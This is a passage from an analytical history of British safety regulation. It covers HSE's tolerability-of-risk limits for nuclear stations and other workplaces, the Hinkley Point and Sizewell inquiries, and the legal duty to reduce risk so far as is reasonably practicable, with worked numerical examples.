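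### Hinkley Point and the stricter figure

The next reactor proposed in Britain was Hinkley Point C in Somerset. Six weeks after HSE published its document, a minister told the Lords that the Hinkley inquiry would scrutinise the document. Michael Barnes QC held the inquiry, and HSE gave evidence. According to HSE, Barnes largely accepted the document as a clear and accurate explanation of the risks and of the standards HSE's inspectors applied. However, he proposed stricter numbers for both workers and the public.

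For workers, he suggested that the average risk at a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE objected that an average depends on who is counted. Suppose that 100 people at a station each run a risk of 1 in 1,000. If the operator also counts 400 office staff who run no risk, the average falls to 1 in 5,000, though nobody is safer. HSE thought the figure useful as a check for managers but not as a standard of tolerability. This seems right, because a plant could meet a limit on the average while some of its workers ran risks above the individual limit of 1 in 1,000.

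The disagreement over the limit for the public was harder to resolve. Barnes proposed 1 in 100,000, ten times stricter than HSE's limit. According to HSE's summary, he proposed it for "such plant", a phrase that follows a paragraph about large hazardous plants of every kind. HSE nevertheless read him as saying "in effect" what he needed in order to find this one station acceptable. That reading has some merit, because an inspector at a planning inquiry hears evidence about one site, and an oil or chemical company would have had no reason to come to Somerset to argue about its own limit. But HSE itself generalised from the nuclear case when it took its 1 in 10,000 limit for those companies from a document about nuclear power stations.

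HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for any large plant in any industry, and made Barnes's figure of 1 in 100,000 the benchmark for new nuclear stations because it was "broadly achievable and measurable" there. The benchmark was based on what modern engineering could deliver, whereas HSE had defended the limit as the most risk people should have to tolerate. If engineering improves, the benchmark can become stricter without anyone changing their mind about tolerable risk.

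The change from a limit to a benchmark affected a few people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) added the risks from normal operation and accidents and concluded that most people near a station would be at or near 1 in a million. Some might be close to the benchmark, and "a handful could be a little above that level". That handful would have been a reason to refuse the station or change its design under Barnes's limit, as HSE reported it, but under the benchmark they were a reason to see whether further improvement was practicable. HSE's accident figures were pessimistic, since they assumed that the most exposed person was always in the danger area and that no emergency measures would help, so there might have been no one above the benchmark.

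HSE's inspectors then carried the limits into their new Safety Assessment Principles. Each "basic safety limit" is a level that a proposed plant must satisfy before the inspectors will consider it for a licence. The "basic safety objective" is a lower level, at which they need not press the operator for more. HSE explained that further examination would not be worth the inspectors' time. It compared the principles as a whole to a yardstick, with the probabilities as the numbers marked on it and good engineering practice as the stick. An operator whose calculations met the objective could still fail if the engineering behind them was poor.

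### The limit for a whole programme of reactors

A limit on individual risk does not deal with an accident that contaminates a large area or kills hundreds of people over several decades. The Health and Safety Executive could not calculate the total harm from such accidents, so it chose one fairly large accident as a reference point and compared its likelihood with that of other disasters.

*Tolerability of Risk* put the yearly chance of a major accident at Canvey, after the improvements, at 1 in 5,000. For the Thames Barrier it used the specified yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, which was also the predicted chance of an air crash in Britain killing 500 or more people. From these "rough comparisons" it inferred that 1 in 1,000 is the most society will tolerate for a disaster it has little choice about, and that society aims for 1 in 5,000 if possible. Where there is a choice, as with nuclear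 power, people might reasonably demand a lower figure.

Some of the three precedents are better evidence than others. Somebody did choose the figure for the Thames Barrier, but it was the performance expected of a scheme to reduce a natural danger that London would have faced anyway. The figure for air crashes is a forecast scaled down from world experience, and nobody had decided that it was tolerable. HSE's further inference, that a society with a choice can demand better odds, is sensible but does not provide a number.

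HSE also had to decide what size of nuclear accident would be as bad as the one at Canvey. It settled on an accident that would lead to between 100 and 1,000 deaths, immediate or eventual, against more than 1,500 casualties at Canvey. It set the nuclear figure lower because a reactor accident could make land and buildings unusable for years and have long-term effects on health, and because people might be more averse to death from radiation than from other causes. But most of the people who received a dose would come to no harm, and most of those who died would do so years later, from cancer. HSE admitted that people find it hard to compare such an outcome with burning or drowning. It said it could use such a wide range because the number of deaths would depend on chance factors such as the weather, and because the calculated likelihood of an accident killing 100 did not differ much from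 that of one killing 1,000. Much larger accidents were substantially less likely.

In 1988 HSE applied a limit to the whole country, concluding that one such accident in 10,000 years across a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. This is stricter than the line that the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances later drew through the Canvey point for transport, which allows an accident killing 100 people once in 1,000 years and one killing 1,000 people once in 10,000 years. More importantly, all the reactors in a programme share a fixed allowance, so each additional reactor leaves less for the others.

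In both editions, HSE compared its estimates of the actual risk from reactors with the risk from Canvey. In 1988 it suggested that 20 modern reactors might have about a tenth of Canvey's chance of an accident of comparable size, but its calculations took little account of human error. In 1992 it took as much account of human error as it could, and wrote that between 20 and 50 reactors would have about the same chance as Canvey. The table converts these statements into frequencies, taking Canvey's chance as 1 in 5,000.

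| | Whole programme, per year | Each reactor, if there are 20 | Each reactor, if there are 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in 1988 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Estimate in 1988, for 20 reactors | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | |
| Estimate in 1992, for 20 to 50 reactors | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

On the 1988 estimate, the risk from a programme of 20 reactors is one fifth of the limit. On the 1992 estimate, the risk from a programme of 20 to 50 reactors is twice the limit, so somewhere between 10 and 25 reactors would reach it. All these figures are rough, and HSE wrote "so far as can be calculated" more than once, but an estimate of double the permitted risk is still awkward for the 1988 limit.

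HSE dropped the programme limit in the 1992 edition without mentioning this calculation. It gave other reasons. Nobody knew how safe future designs would be, and decisions on new stations would come one at a time, perhaps on proposals from competing companies. Whether the total risk was tolerable would also depend on the benefits that society saw in nuclear power, including what it would avoid by burning less fossil fuel. HSE accepted that there must be some maximum number of reactors, but said that it could not specify one from estimates of risk alone. It decided instead to limit the risk of a major accident at any one plant, though the passage announcing this change gives no figure.

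These are practical reasons, and a regulator would find it hard to refuse a good design because earlier stations had used up the national allowance. But a country's residents are exposed to all its reactors together, and HSE had written that the risk from the whole family of plants mattered more than the risk from one. If each plant has only its own limit, the total risk rises with every new station and has no cap. HSE had also left existing reactors out of the programme limit. Britain had about 35 of them, some nearing the end of their lives, and French reactors could affect southern England too. HSE was still reviewing the oldest stations, but otherwise described this risk as one that "exists and is accepted", without saying who had accepted it.

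The Safety Assessment Principles of 1992 also apply, with minor exceptions, to individual plants. The Health and Safety Executive argued that if each plant met them, the risk from a site with two, three or four plants would still be small enough. Developers have continued to calculate the risk for one design at a time. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR, a more recent pressurised water reactor, estimates the yearly frequency of accidents at such a reactor that could cause more than 100 immediate or eventual deaths.

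### Who could challenge the numbers

Few risk limits face the public scrutiny that HSE's did. HSE had to submit evidence to a public inquiry, where opponents could question how it had arrived at its limits. An independent inspector then published his own figure, and HSE changed what it expected of new reactors as a result. That change is the best evidence that the scrutiny was real. Without the inquiry, HSE might have left new stations subject only to the limit of 1 in 10,000 and the general duty to improve on it.

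Objectors came to these inquiries with fewer resources than the industry. At a preliminary meeting for Sizewell in June 1982, John Howell, counsel for Friends of the Earth, asked for public money for objectors, whom he compared to David facing Goliath. He argued that the inquiry would not look fair without it. Layfield passed the objectors' arguments to the Energy Secretary, Nigel Lawson, and asked him to consider them, according to Hansard (1982). Hansard's *Sizewell reactor inquiry* records that Lawson refused the money. A group that wants to dispute a reactor's estimated failure rate needs engineers who can rebuild the calculation, and the CEGB already employed such people. Objectors did not need engineers to ask why 1 in 10,000 was tolerable, but they were much worse placed to show that a reactor would not meet that limit.

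Kay, an economist, thought the inquiry had failed for another reason. In his view, Layfield had to arbitrate between the CEGB's technically competent but one-sided case and protesters whose objections did not depend on facts or analysis. Kay considered the result a waste of time and money as an assessment of costs and benefits, and believed Sizewell B should not have gone ahead. He wanted inquiries to investigate for themselves. Yet *The context and conduct of the Sizewell B inquiry*, written while the hearings were still going on, describes Layfield's approach as unusually independent and says the statutory inquiry was turning into something like a commission of investigation. Both descriptions may be fair, since an inspector can ask searching questions and still depend on the parties for most of the answers.

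Other critics objected to what inquiries leave out. Wynne's *Rationality and Ritual* examines an earlier hearing, into nuclear fuel reprocessing at Windscale in Cumbria, and argues that such inquiries resemble rituals, with rules and scope that the organisers take for granted. The limits at Sizewell were partly practical. *Sizewell B nuclear inquiry*, an analysis of the first year of hearings, concluded that the policy for reviewing safety restricted the examination of many specific parts of the design and pushed objectors towards general issues that nobody could settle.

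Wynne's objection applies to the numbers as well as to the reactors. By the time the Hinkley Point inquiry opened, HSE had framed tolerability as a yearly probability of death, so the obvious way to challenge HSE was to propose a different probability, as Barnes did. Someone who thought the real issue was nuclear waste, or whether the country needed the electricity, would gain little by arguing for 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. But Layfield's inquiry achieved much more than a ritual usually does, because it led to a published explanation of the whole system of regulation.

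The inquiries also put questions about tolerability to the regulator rather than the government. In February 1989 the MP Paul Flynn asked whether the Energy Secretary would submit evidence on tolerability for cross-examination at Hinkley Point. The minister Michael Spicer said no and pointed out that HSE had given evidence (Hansard, 1989). HSE could defend its estimates and comparisons, but not the decision that nuclear power was worth the risk, because it had no authority to make that decision.

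Parliament had little opportunity to make it either. Frank Dobson, an opposition MP, asked for Barnes's report before the government announced its decision. But the Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, released the report, which argued for a stricter limit, only on 6 September 1990, the day he consented to Hinkley Point C (Hansard, 1990). He left the question of money to a review planned for 1994.

The public sometimes received a garbled version of HSE's figures. Connor began his newspaper report on the 1992 edition with a million-to-one chance of a nuclear accident killing people who lived nearby. HSE's figure of about 1 in a million was the yearly risk of death for one person near a station. The chance that an accident kills *somebody* can be much higher when many people live nearby. Much of HSE's argument depends on the distinction between these two risks.

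In 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, led by John Fingleton, recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. On 13 March 2026 the government supported all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the government promised an independent panel of experts to review how regulators and industry interpret the Tolerability of Risk framework. Ministers would bring an electoral mandate that HSE never had, but they also want to build reactors faster, and a panel of experts would not represent the opinion of the public in the sense Layfield meant.

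At the end of the 1992 document, the Health and Safety Executive described its account as the best estimate a regulator could make with expert advice, and left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefit against the risk.

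## How Britain extended the framework to all work hazards

In May 1999 HSE published a draft of *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which extended its framework for nuclear power stations to every hazard under the Health and Safety at Work Act, from chemical works to fairgrounds. It issued the final version in 2001. The limits on individual risk stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, but HSE's argument now relied on them much less and on established good practice more. HSE also counted distrust, dread and unfairness as reasons to regulate a hazard even when few people died from it.

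### Why HSE explained its decisions

The 1974 Act had left employers largely free to choose how to reduce risk. It followed a review by Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, who found that detailed safety rules could require both too much and too little. *Mobilizing risk* (Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of powered saws. A museum had to fit several guards to a saw that ran behind a fence, but inspectors could not make a factory fully enclose a mechanically fed saw, even where this would have made it much safer at little cost. The Act replaced many such rules with a general duty. Employers then wanted to know how much risk reduction was enough, and HSE said they and others were asking this more and more often.

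The public had different worries. HSE said that the railways, food safety and mad cow disease (a fatal brain disease of cattle that people could catch from beef) had intensified the demand for openness. According to *Why talk of risk is full of hazards* (Hinde, 1997), the handling of food scares had helped bring confidence in scientists' objectivity to an all-time low. HSE thought people were relying more on regulators because they could neither assess many new hazards nor avoid them. Someone afraid of additives, for example, could give up processed food only at great expense. But people also trusted experts less than before, and HSE accepted that it would have to earn their trust.

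HSE said the document was meant to show which factors informed its decisions, help other regulators decide consistently, open its approach to scrutiny, and reassure people that it would not let industry impose intolerable risks on them. The last two aims could conflict, because closer scrutiny might give people new reasons to worry. At the launch, Bill Callaghan, who chaired the Health and Safety Commission, said, "The Commission is not against risk," and explained that its job included trading off benefits against risks and costs (EHS Today, *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*, 2002).

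### The quarrel at the Royal Society

HSE was writing after a bitter dispute about whether experts can measure risk objectively. In 1983 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had published the report *Risk Assessment*. According to Times Higher Education's *Hard facts and erratic people*, the Society saw itself as helping the government in its duty to remove as much risk as reasonably possible. When the Society decided to revise the report, it asked social scientists to contribute chapters on how people perceive and manage risk.

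Nick Pidgeon, first author of the chapter on perception, described what followed in an interview with Heyman and Brown (2012), published in *Perspectives on the 'lens of risk' interview series*. His first draft took up Fischhoff's argument that risk assessment involves judgement at every step, so no figure for the "real" risk can be free of values. The Society's reviewers objected. They also disliked a table showing that specialists used several definitions of risk, because the Society wanted to define it only as the probability that a particular adverse event occurs in a stated period or results from a particular challenge. Pidgeon's group stood by its argument, which it had checked with leading researchers abroad. The result was the Royal Society's *Risk Analysis, Perception and Management* (1992), which the Society still describes as the views of its authors, not a Royal Society report.

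The first four chapters, written by engineers, statisticians and natural scientists, separated objective risk from perceived risk. The fifth, by Pidgeon, opened by stating that this separation was no longer a mainstream position. At the launch, a psychologist asked the meeting to drop the term "social construction of risk", and the meeting broke up amid shouting and hissing, according to the anthropologist Mary Douglas, whom Hinde quotes.

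The Department of Transport, for example, judged a road's safety by its casualties, and in 1991 its most senior official said it would fund traffic calming to reduce casualties, not to relieve anxiety. By that measure the roads had become much safer, since the death rate for children was less than half what it had been in the 1920s. The geographer John Adams replied that parents no longer let their children play outside or walk to school. If fear keeps children off a road, few of them will die on it, however dangerous it is. His argument is strong because it holds even if risk is real. An engineer could estimate the danger better by counting deaths per mile walked, but somebody would still have to decide whether deaths per mile or deaths per child mattered more.

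Pidgeon also thought risk was real, since hazards kill people whatever anyone believes. He is fairly sure that HSE's policy staff read the social science chapters, because HSE then paid for three research projects in the field. One led to a book on the social amplification of risk, the theory that news coverage and institutions can magnify or shrink the public's response to a hazard. By 1997 some scientists had changed their minds too. Times Higher Education reported that Derek Burke, who chaired the government's advisory committee on novel foods, admitted he had been wrong to think experts only had to decide whether a new food was safe.

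In 2001 HSE adopted many of the social scientists' findings. It wrote that people care whether they understand a hazard, whether they can control their exposure, whether they chose the risk and whether the danger is fairly shared. It also accepted that people who reject the value judgements behind a risk assessment may regard the result as illegitimate, as many did when the owners of the Brent Spar oil platform proposed to dump it at sea. But HSE kept the distinction that Pidgeon had attacked, still writing of a gap between "public perceptions" and "objective analysis", and it kept its numerical limits. It added societal concerns as a second consideration beside the calculated risk. HSE's triangular diagram of the framework shows both increasing together towards the unacceptable region at the top, though only individual risk has a unit of measurement.

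### Six stages and three kinds of justification

HSE set out its decision process in six stages.

| Stage | What HSE does | Example or method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decides whether the issue belongs to it | People may oppose an airport on safety grounds when they mainly object to a spoiled view or lower house prices. HSE may leave that to politicians. |
| 2 | Defines the problem and assesses the risk | The slow replacement of old trains could be a problem of transport policy or of public safety. |
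| 3 | Compares the options | Banning one solvent may lead firms to use a more hazardous one. |
| 4 | Chooses an option | HSE looks for one that interested parties will support. |
| 5 | Puts the decision into effect | It can propose new law, issue guidance or enforce existing law. |
| 6 | Checks the results | It may find that better technology has made the agreed precautions out of date. |

In practice, HSE often returned to an earlier stage when it learned something new. It consulted interested parties throughout, but when they could not agree, the Commission decided or advised ministers.

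A study of Pinner Fair, in north-west London, shows that the process may depend very little on probabilities. About 50,000 people a year crowd into the town's central streets among large fairground rides. In 1993 HSE watched workers set up, run and dismantle the fair, compared it with similar events, and considered the views of residents, the council and the police. It then ranked the risks on a five-point scale from very low to very high. The council, the emergency services and the showmen's guild agreed on changes, and when HSE returned in 1994 it found significant improvements.

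The first two stages determine which objections count later. When HSE considered spending on railway safety, it could not ask whether the health service would save more lives with the same money, since that was a question for the government. Wynne had criticised public inquiries for taking their own scope for granted. HSE still set its own scope, but it said where the boundary was and that its framing of an issue had to be one that society regarded as valid.

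HSE also explained more clearly than before how it justified its approach. It distinguished three "pure" criteria that regulators use. An equity-based criterion gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. A utility-based criterion compares the benefit of a safety measure with its cost, and a technology-based one requires the best available controls whatever the circumstances. HSE saw faults in each. Equity can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Utility sets no upper bound on the risk one person may bear. Technology, applied strictly, would require furniture factories to be as clean as those that make medicines. HSE claimed that its framework combined the strengths of all three, with equity mainly governing the top band and utility the rest, and technology contributing throughout.

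This gave the upper limit a new justification. A right to protection is a better reason for having a limit than the death rates in dangerous jobs that HSE had used in 1988, because the right holds even if every employer is careless. But it does not show where the limit should be, and HSE kept its existing numbers. Having two limits also fits awkwardly with an unconditional right, since the limit for workers allows ten times as much risk as the limit for the public. Workers' wages and choice of job may justify the difference, but then the level of protection depends on conditions.

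### Good practice before the estimate

For most workplaces, HSE expected employers to adopt recognised good practice as a minimum, "irrespective of specific risk estimates". For example, moving machine parts near a worker must have a guard, even if the machine runs for only five minutes a day. Employers needed a further assessment only where no relevant good practice existed or HSE thought the existing practice inadequate.

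HSE assessed the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, so employers could not lower the reported risk by spreading it among more workers. Suppose a machine gives a full-time operator a 1 in 2,000 chance of death each year. If ten people shared the job equally, each would face a risk of 1 in 20,000, although the machine would be just as dangerous. HSE gave the example of an employer who regularly dismisses workers and replaces them. The courts had already encouraged HSE to begin with the hazard. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal ruled that "risks" in the part of the Act that protects the public meant the possibility of danger, so prosecutors did not have to prove actual danger.

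Somebody has to decide what counts as good practice, and that decision also has to be justified. HSE gave most authority to legislation, approved codes and government guidance, but would also consider standards from technical bodies and guidance from trade federations. It argued that its good practice already rested on its own risk assessments, so an employer who followed the practice was indirectly following the assessment. The argument is reasonable, and good practice is much more useful to a small firm than a table of probabilities. But an outsider can look up and dispute a limit such as 1 in 10,000 much more easily than they can find out why a committee chose one kind of guard over another, or how much the industry's own view of what was affordable influenced the choice.

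### When concern outweighs an average

Domestic gas was HSE's main example of a risk that needed attention even though it was numerically low. Between 1994 and 1999, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from gas killed about 1 person in 1,510,000 a year in Great Britain, which is below the 1 in a million level at which HSE normally stops asking for improvements. HSE still took firm enforcement action and publicised the need for annual safety checks. Some of the incidents happened because unscrupulous landlords had skipped a simple check to save money, endangering their tenants, who were often young. HSE wrote that societal concerns about such cases in effect "override averaged numerical considerations".

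The landlord saves money while the tenant bears the risk, and that unfairness is a good reason to act. But the national average was a poor guide to the tenants' risk, so the example does not show that HSE put feelings above the risk figures. If half the deaths were among the 2% of people with the worst-maintained appliances, their risk would be 25 times the average, or about 1 in 60,000, which is in the tolerable band. Even in the lowest band, the law requires reasonably practicable precautions, and an annual check is cheap, so HSE could have justified its policy entirely within the older framework.

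Adventure sports are a clearer case. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, ministers asked the Commission to consult on licensing the companies that ran such activities. In its consultation paper, the Commission acknowledged that few people had died in the past, and that the government normally kept licensing for work such as making explosives, running nuclear plants or handling asbestos. Respondents still wanted licensing, and it began in 1996. HSE suggested that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people into challenging situations. That expectation is more than a reaction to headlines, because parents can rarely check an instructor's competence.

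HSE did not explain how strong a concern had to be to outweigh a low death rate. It warned elsewhere that regulators should not act "slavishly" under pressure, because some concerns turn out to be passing moods. Lyme Bay might have looked like one if fewer people had answered the consultation. HSE also defined societal concerns partly by the damage an event could do to the institutions responsible for protecting people, such as Parliament or the government of the day. Loss of trust can do harm if people stop following sound advice. But under this definition, a hazard that embarrasses ministers may receive more attention than one that kills more people unnoticed. The regulator judging the concern is also one of the institutions whose reputation is at stake.

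### Limits that "rarely bite"

HSE restated its upper limits but said they "rarely bite", partly because hazards that expose people to such high individual risks usually also raise societal concerns, which often decide whether the risk is acceptable. HSE had also derived the limits for the activities that were hardest to control, and most industries did much better. In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services, all far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers.

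These figures are averages for whole industries, and HSE had objected when Barnes proposed using an average, because it could hide the people at most risk. If 1 construction worker in 50 ran a risk of 1 in 1,000, that group would account for less than half of the deaths counted in the industry's average. The averages therefore suggest that few people are at the limit, but they do not prove that nobody is.

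The best reason for having a limit that rarely applies is that it protects workers whose risks are expensive to reduce. Suppose ten workers each have a 1 in 500 chance of dying from their job every year, an average of one death every 50 years. HSE valued a prevented death at about £1 million in 2001, so eliminating the risk would be worth about £20,000 a year. If the only safer method cost £1 million a year, the employer could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate and carry on. The limit would forbid this unless there were exceptional reasons to continue.

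A limit that rarely applies cannot keep most people safe, and few people have reason to challenge it. Average death rates at work had fallen, but HSE referred back to its 1988 derivation and did not repeat it with newer figures.

HSE's numbers did affect decisions when it advised councils about new building near chemical plants. It advised against most significant housing developments where a hypothetical resident's risk of death was above 10 in a million a year, and did not object on safety grounds below 1 in a million. In between, it considered the size of the development and who would live there. The upper figure is a tenth of the limit for the public, which is 100 in a million. A family already living with a risk of 50 in a million was therefore within the limit, but HSE would advise against building an estate beside them. It explained that refusing permission for new houses cost relatively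 little compared with making an existing site safer. The stricter figure therefore does not mean that the existing family's risk is intolerable.

The outright bans that HSE described were not based on the limits either. HSE cited 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily. The government had banned it in 1967 because nobody could be confident of controlling it. The law also barred people under 18 from certain work with lead, originally mainly for ethical reasons, and a later consultation showed that the public was still concerned.

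### Who read the document and who agreed

The 1999 draft drew over 150 responses, many on behalf of several organisations, compared with 24 for the 1988 document. Its website received around 10,000 hits. By HSE's own account, most comments were favourable, respondents welcomed the extension beyond nuclear power, and nobody identified an area where the tolerability criteria would create difficulties. The lack of reported difficulties is less impressive than it sounds, because a limit that rarely applies will seldom cause companies trouble. Some readers thought HSE was moving away from basing decisions on risk, so it gave risk assessment more space in the final version.

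For HSE's *Evaluation of reducing risks, protecting people*, researchers later surveyed HSE's stakeholder groups by telephone to find out how far the document had reached them, then held in-depth interviews and focus groups about its contents and effects. Rick (2004) found that it met its aims for most readers but served some groups better than others, and recommended presenting the material in several ways and doing more to make people aware of it. HSE's ambitions for the document now seem modest. HSE writes on its website that it would not expect the average dutyholder to look at these pages, which it publishes for openness and because some safety professionals and academics find them useful.

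None of this shows that the public endorsed the numbers. A consultation gathers views only from people who choose to respond, and the evaluation was about whether stakeholders knew the document and whether it made HSE's reasoning clear. An employer may find the limit of 1 in 10,000 clear while a family living beside his factory thinks it is far too high.

### Whether the numbers disguise other reasons

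HSE published the main criticisms of risk assessment and answered them. Critics claimed that officials used it capriciously to legitimise decisions, for example by allowing an unpopular development in one area but not in another. They also complained that an assessment made for one population might ignore the risk to others, that treating a problem as one of risk could undermine precaution, and that a single number left out matters such as trust. HSE replied that many of these criticisms rested on mistaken beliefs about how experts carry out and use risk assessments. It said there was "overwhelming evidence" that the results were often essential when properly used, which meant framing the problem well, stating the assessment's limitations and using the results to "inform rather than to dictate decisions".

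This reply depends largely on the words "properly used". The critics were complaining about misuse, and describing proper use does not show that misuse is rare. The last condition even makes misuse harder to detect, because an official who had already made up his mind could truthfully say that an estimate had informed him.

A fairer test of the charge is whether a different estimate would have changed the decision and, if not, whether HSE admitted it. In its planning advice, a different estimate clearly could have changed the decision, and HSE applied the same starting figures to housing in every town, which gives some protection against arbitrary decisions. In the adventure sports case, the low death rate did not prevent licensing, but the consultation paper stated this openly and HSE explained what had outweighed it. Neither account overstates how far a calculation settled the matter.

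The charge is more convincing against the upper limits. A reader could easily take the limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public's main protection, although good practice and societal concerns decide most cases. The 50-death criterion also gains authority from a ministerial judgement about Canvey Island, but HSE gave no reference for that judgement. HSE described its criteria as guidelines to be used with common sense, which is how it used them. But this makes it hard for anyone outside HSE to prove that the criteria have been misapplied.

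### Why the framework suited Britain

HSE says openly that some risk of death is tolerable, which is unusual in Europe. *Varieties of Risk Regulation in Europe* compares workplace safety in four countries. It contrasts Britain, which explicitly allows regulators to weigh risk against cost and benefit, with countries that set ambitious safety goals. Rothstein, Borraz and Huber (2013) argue that risk-based approaches "colonised" British government but spread unevenly elsewhere.

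According to Rothstein's *Exploring national cultures of risk governance*, French citizens expect the state to provide security, and the French constitution guarantees equality. Both make it hard for officials to say that some people may have to suffer for the collective good. During the 2009 flu pandemic, vaccinating a third of the population would have provided herd immunity, but the health minister had no legal grounds for choosing which third and decided to vaccinate everyone. The German constitution requires the state to protect people from danger. The courts tolerate very small "residual" risks, but they treat danger as either present or absent and have no way to weigh degrees of risk against cost. When opponents of nuclear power took the authorities to court in the 1970s and 1980s, judges could not agree on a definition of acceptable risk and gave inconsistent rulings.

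German officials do use probabilities. The state commits to protecting people against any flood likely to occur at least once in 100 years, and it gives a thinly populated valley the same protection as a city. The British practice of weighing safety against its cost is therefore a bigger obstacle in Germany than the use of a number, because it can leave some people less protected when protecting them is more expensive.

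National character cannot be the whole explanation, because the same approach has not taken hold in British food law. Demeritt and colleagues point out that British businesses have had an absolute duty for almost 150 years not to sell food that is injurious to health, whereas an employer can stay within the law even if people die in its workplace, provided its precautions were reasonable. The food scares that helped persuade HSE to publish its reasoning therefore came from a field where the law allowed no such compromise. Demeritt and colleagues also found that European rules and political pressure for deregulation mattered less than regulators' own belief in proportionate action, their wish to deflect blame and their imitation of business methods.

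Blame is central to Rothstein's account. British officials have faced growing demands to answer for bad outcomes, and the language of risk lets them describe an accident as something other than a failure of government. A tolerability limit can serve this purpose, because if a plant within the limit explodes, the regulator can say that nobody had promised complete safety. But HSE called a risk tolerable only if somebody was controlling it properly, so the families of any workers killed could still ask whether the plant had followed good practice and whether HSE's inspectors had checked.

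## The duty to reduce risk below the limit

A British plant can meet every numerical limit, which regulators set as policy, and still break the law. The law requires operators to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, however far below the limits it already is. HSE relied on this duty when it defended the limits, because it could promise people that risk would keep falling as well as stay below a limit. The government's 2025 review of nuclear regulation, which called for ministers to define tolerable risk, also argued that the industry had taken the duty too far.

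### The miner's case and the 1974 Act

The leading case on the meaning of "reasonably practicable" is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Edwards, a miner, died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Mining law required owners to keep roadways secure unless this was not reasonably practicable, and the Board argued that shoring up every roadway in every mine would cost too much. The Court of Appeal found against the Board, holding that it had to justify its precautions on the roadway that collapsed and could not rely on the cost of shoring up all the others.

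Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". Before any accident happened, an owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to avert it. The owner could leave out a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. A precaution was therefore still compulsory if the sacrifice only slightly outweighed the risk.

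Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Section 2 requires employers to protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable, and section 3 extends the duty to other people, such as a plant's neighbours. Breaking either duty is a crime, and under section 40 the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety regulation from HSE, calls such duties goal-based. They usually leave a company free to choose its own methods, whereas a prescriptive rule might set a maximum radiation dose.

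The term "gross disproportion" does not appear in the Act, and judges have treated the idea inconsistently. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) quotes early case law in which the test was only whether precautions were "disproportionate to the risk involved". In a 2011 Supreme Court case about factory noise and deafness, Lord Mance called "gross disproportion" "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts.

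### Gross disproportion in pounds

The hypothetical plant introduced earlier shows what the test can require. Suppose its owners could prevent both of the larger accidents by spending £500,000 on better valves and water sprays. Each accident causes an average of 0.002 deaths a year, so preventing both would avert 0.004 deaths a year, or 0.16 over 40 years. At HSE's 2001 value of about £1 million per prevented death, the benefit is £160,000, which is less than the cost, so the owners could refuse under an ordinary cost-benefit test.

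Under the 1974 Act, operators must multiply the benefit by a disproportion factor before comparing it with the cost. At the Sizewell B inquiry, HSE suggested factors of up to 3 for workers, 2 for members of the public at low risk and 10 for those at high risk. Fingleton describes a similar scale in nuclear practice, from 10 for a plant at the upper limit to 1 at the much lower level where inspectors stop asking for further risk reduction.

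The woman by the fence, whose risk is 15 in a million a year, falls between these two levels, and Fingleton's scale gives factors only for its two ends. Her factor is about 2.3 if it rises linearly with the risk, or about 6.3 if it rises by the same amount each time the risk doubles.

| Factor | Most the owners must spend | Must they buy the £500,000 measure? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at the lower level) | £160,000 | No |
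| 2.3 | about £360,000 | No |
| 6.3 | about £1 million | Yes |
| 10 (at the limit) | £1.6 million | Yes |

The example leaves out injuries, damage and the cost of evacuating a town, any of which would strengthen the case for the valves. But it shows that two engineers could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the owners were committing a crime, because the answer depends on a choice that the law leaves open.

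### What the duty added to the numbers

HSE had no strong reason for setting the public's limit at exactly a tenth of the workers' limit, but this mattered less because operators had a continuing duty to reduce risk below the limit. If someone thought 1 in 10,000 was too high, HSE could reply that no operator was entitled to stay at that level if it could reasonably reduce the risk further. The Netherlands turned its limit on individual risk into a fixed legal one, so Dutch law has to rely more heavily on the number itself.

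The duty also governs plants that are above the limit. Under ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), inspectors may let an old reactor keep running above the limit if its operator can show that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as quickly as it reasonably can. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting the reactor down. Only the legal dose limits, 20 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for the public, are absolute. Because old reactors may be allowed to run above the risk limit, people near them depend on the duty even more than people near new ones.

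But the duty, like good practice, is much harder for outsiders to check than a limit. The woman by the fence can't tell whether the owners were right to refuse the valves unless she knows what the valves cost, how many deaths they would avert and which factor the owners used. The owners do that calculation, and inspectors can choose whether to examine it. The promise of continuing reduction is worth having, but the public must trust the company and the regulator on the same matters where Canvey's residents had insisted on seeing the evidence.

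### The European Commission's challenge

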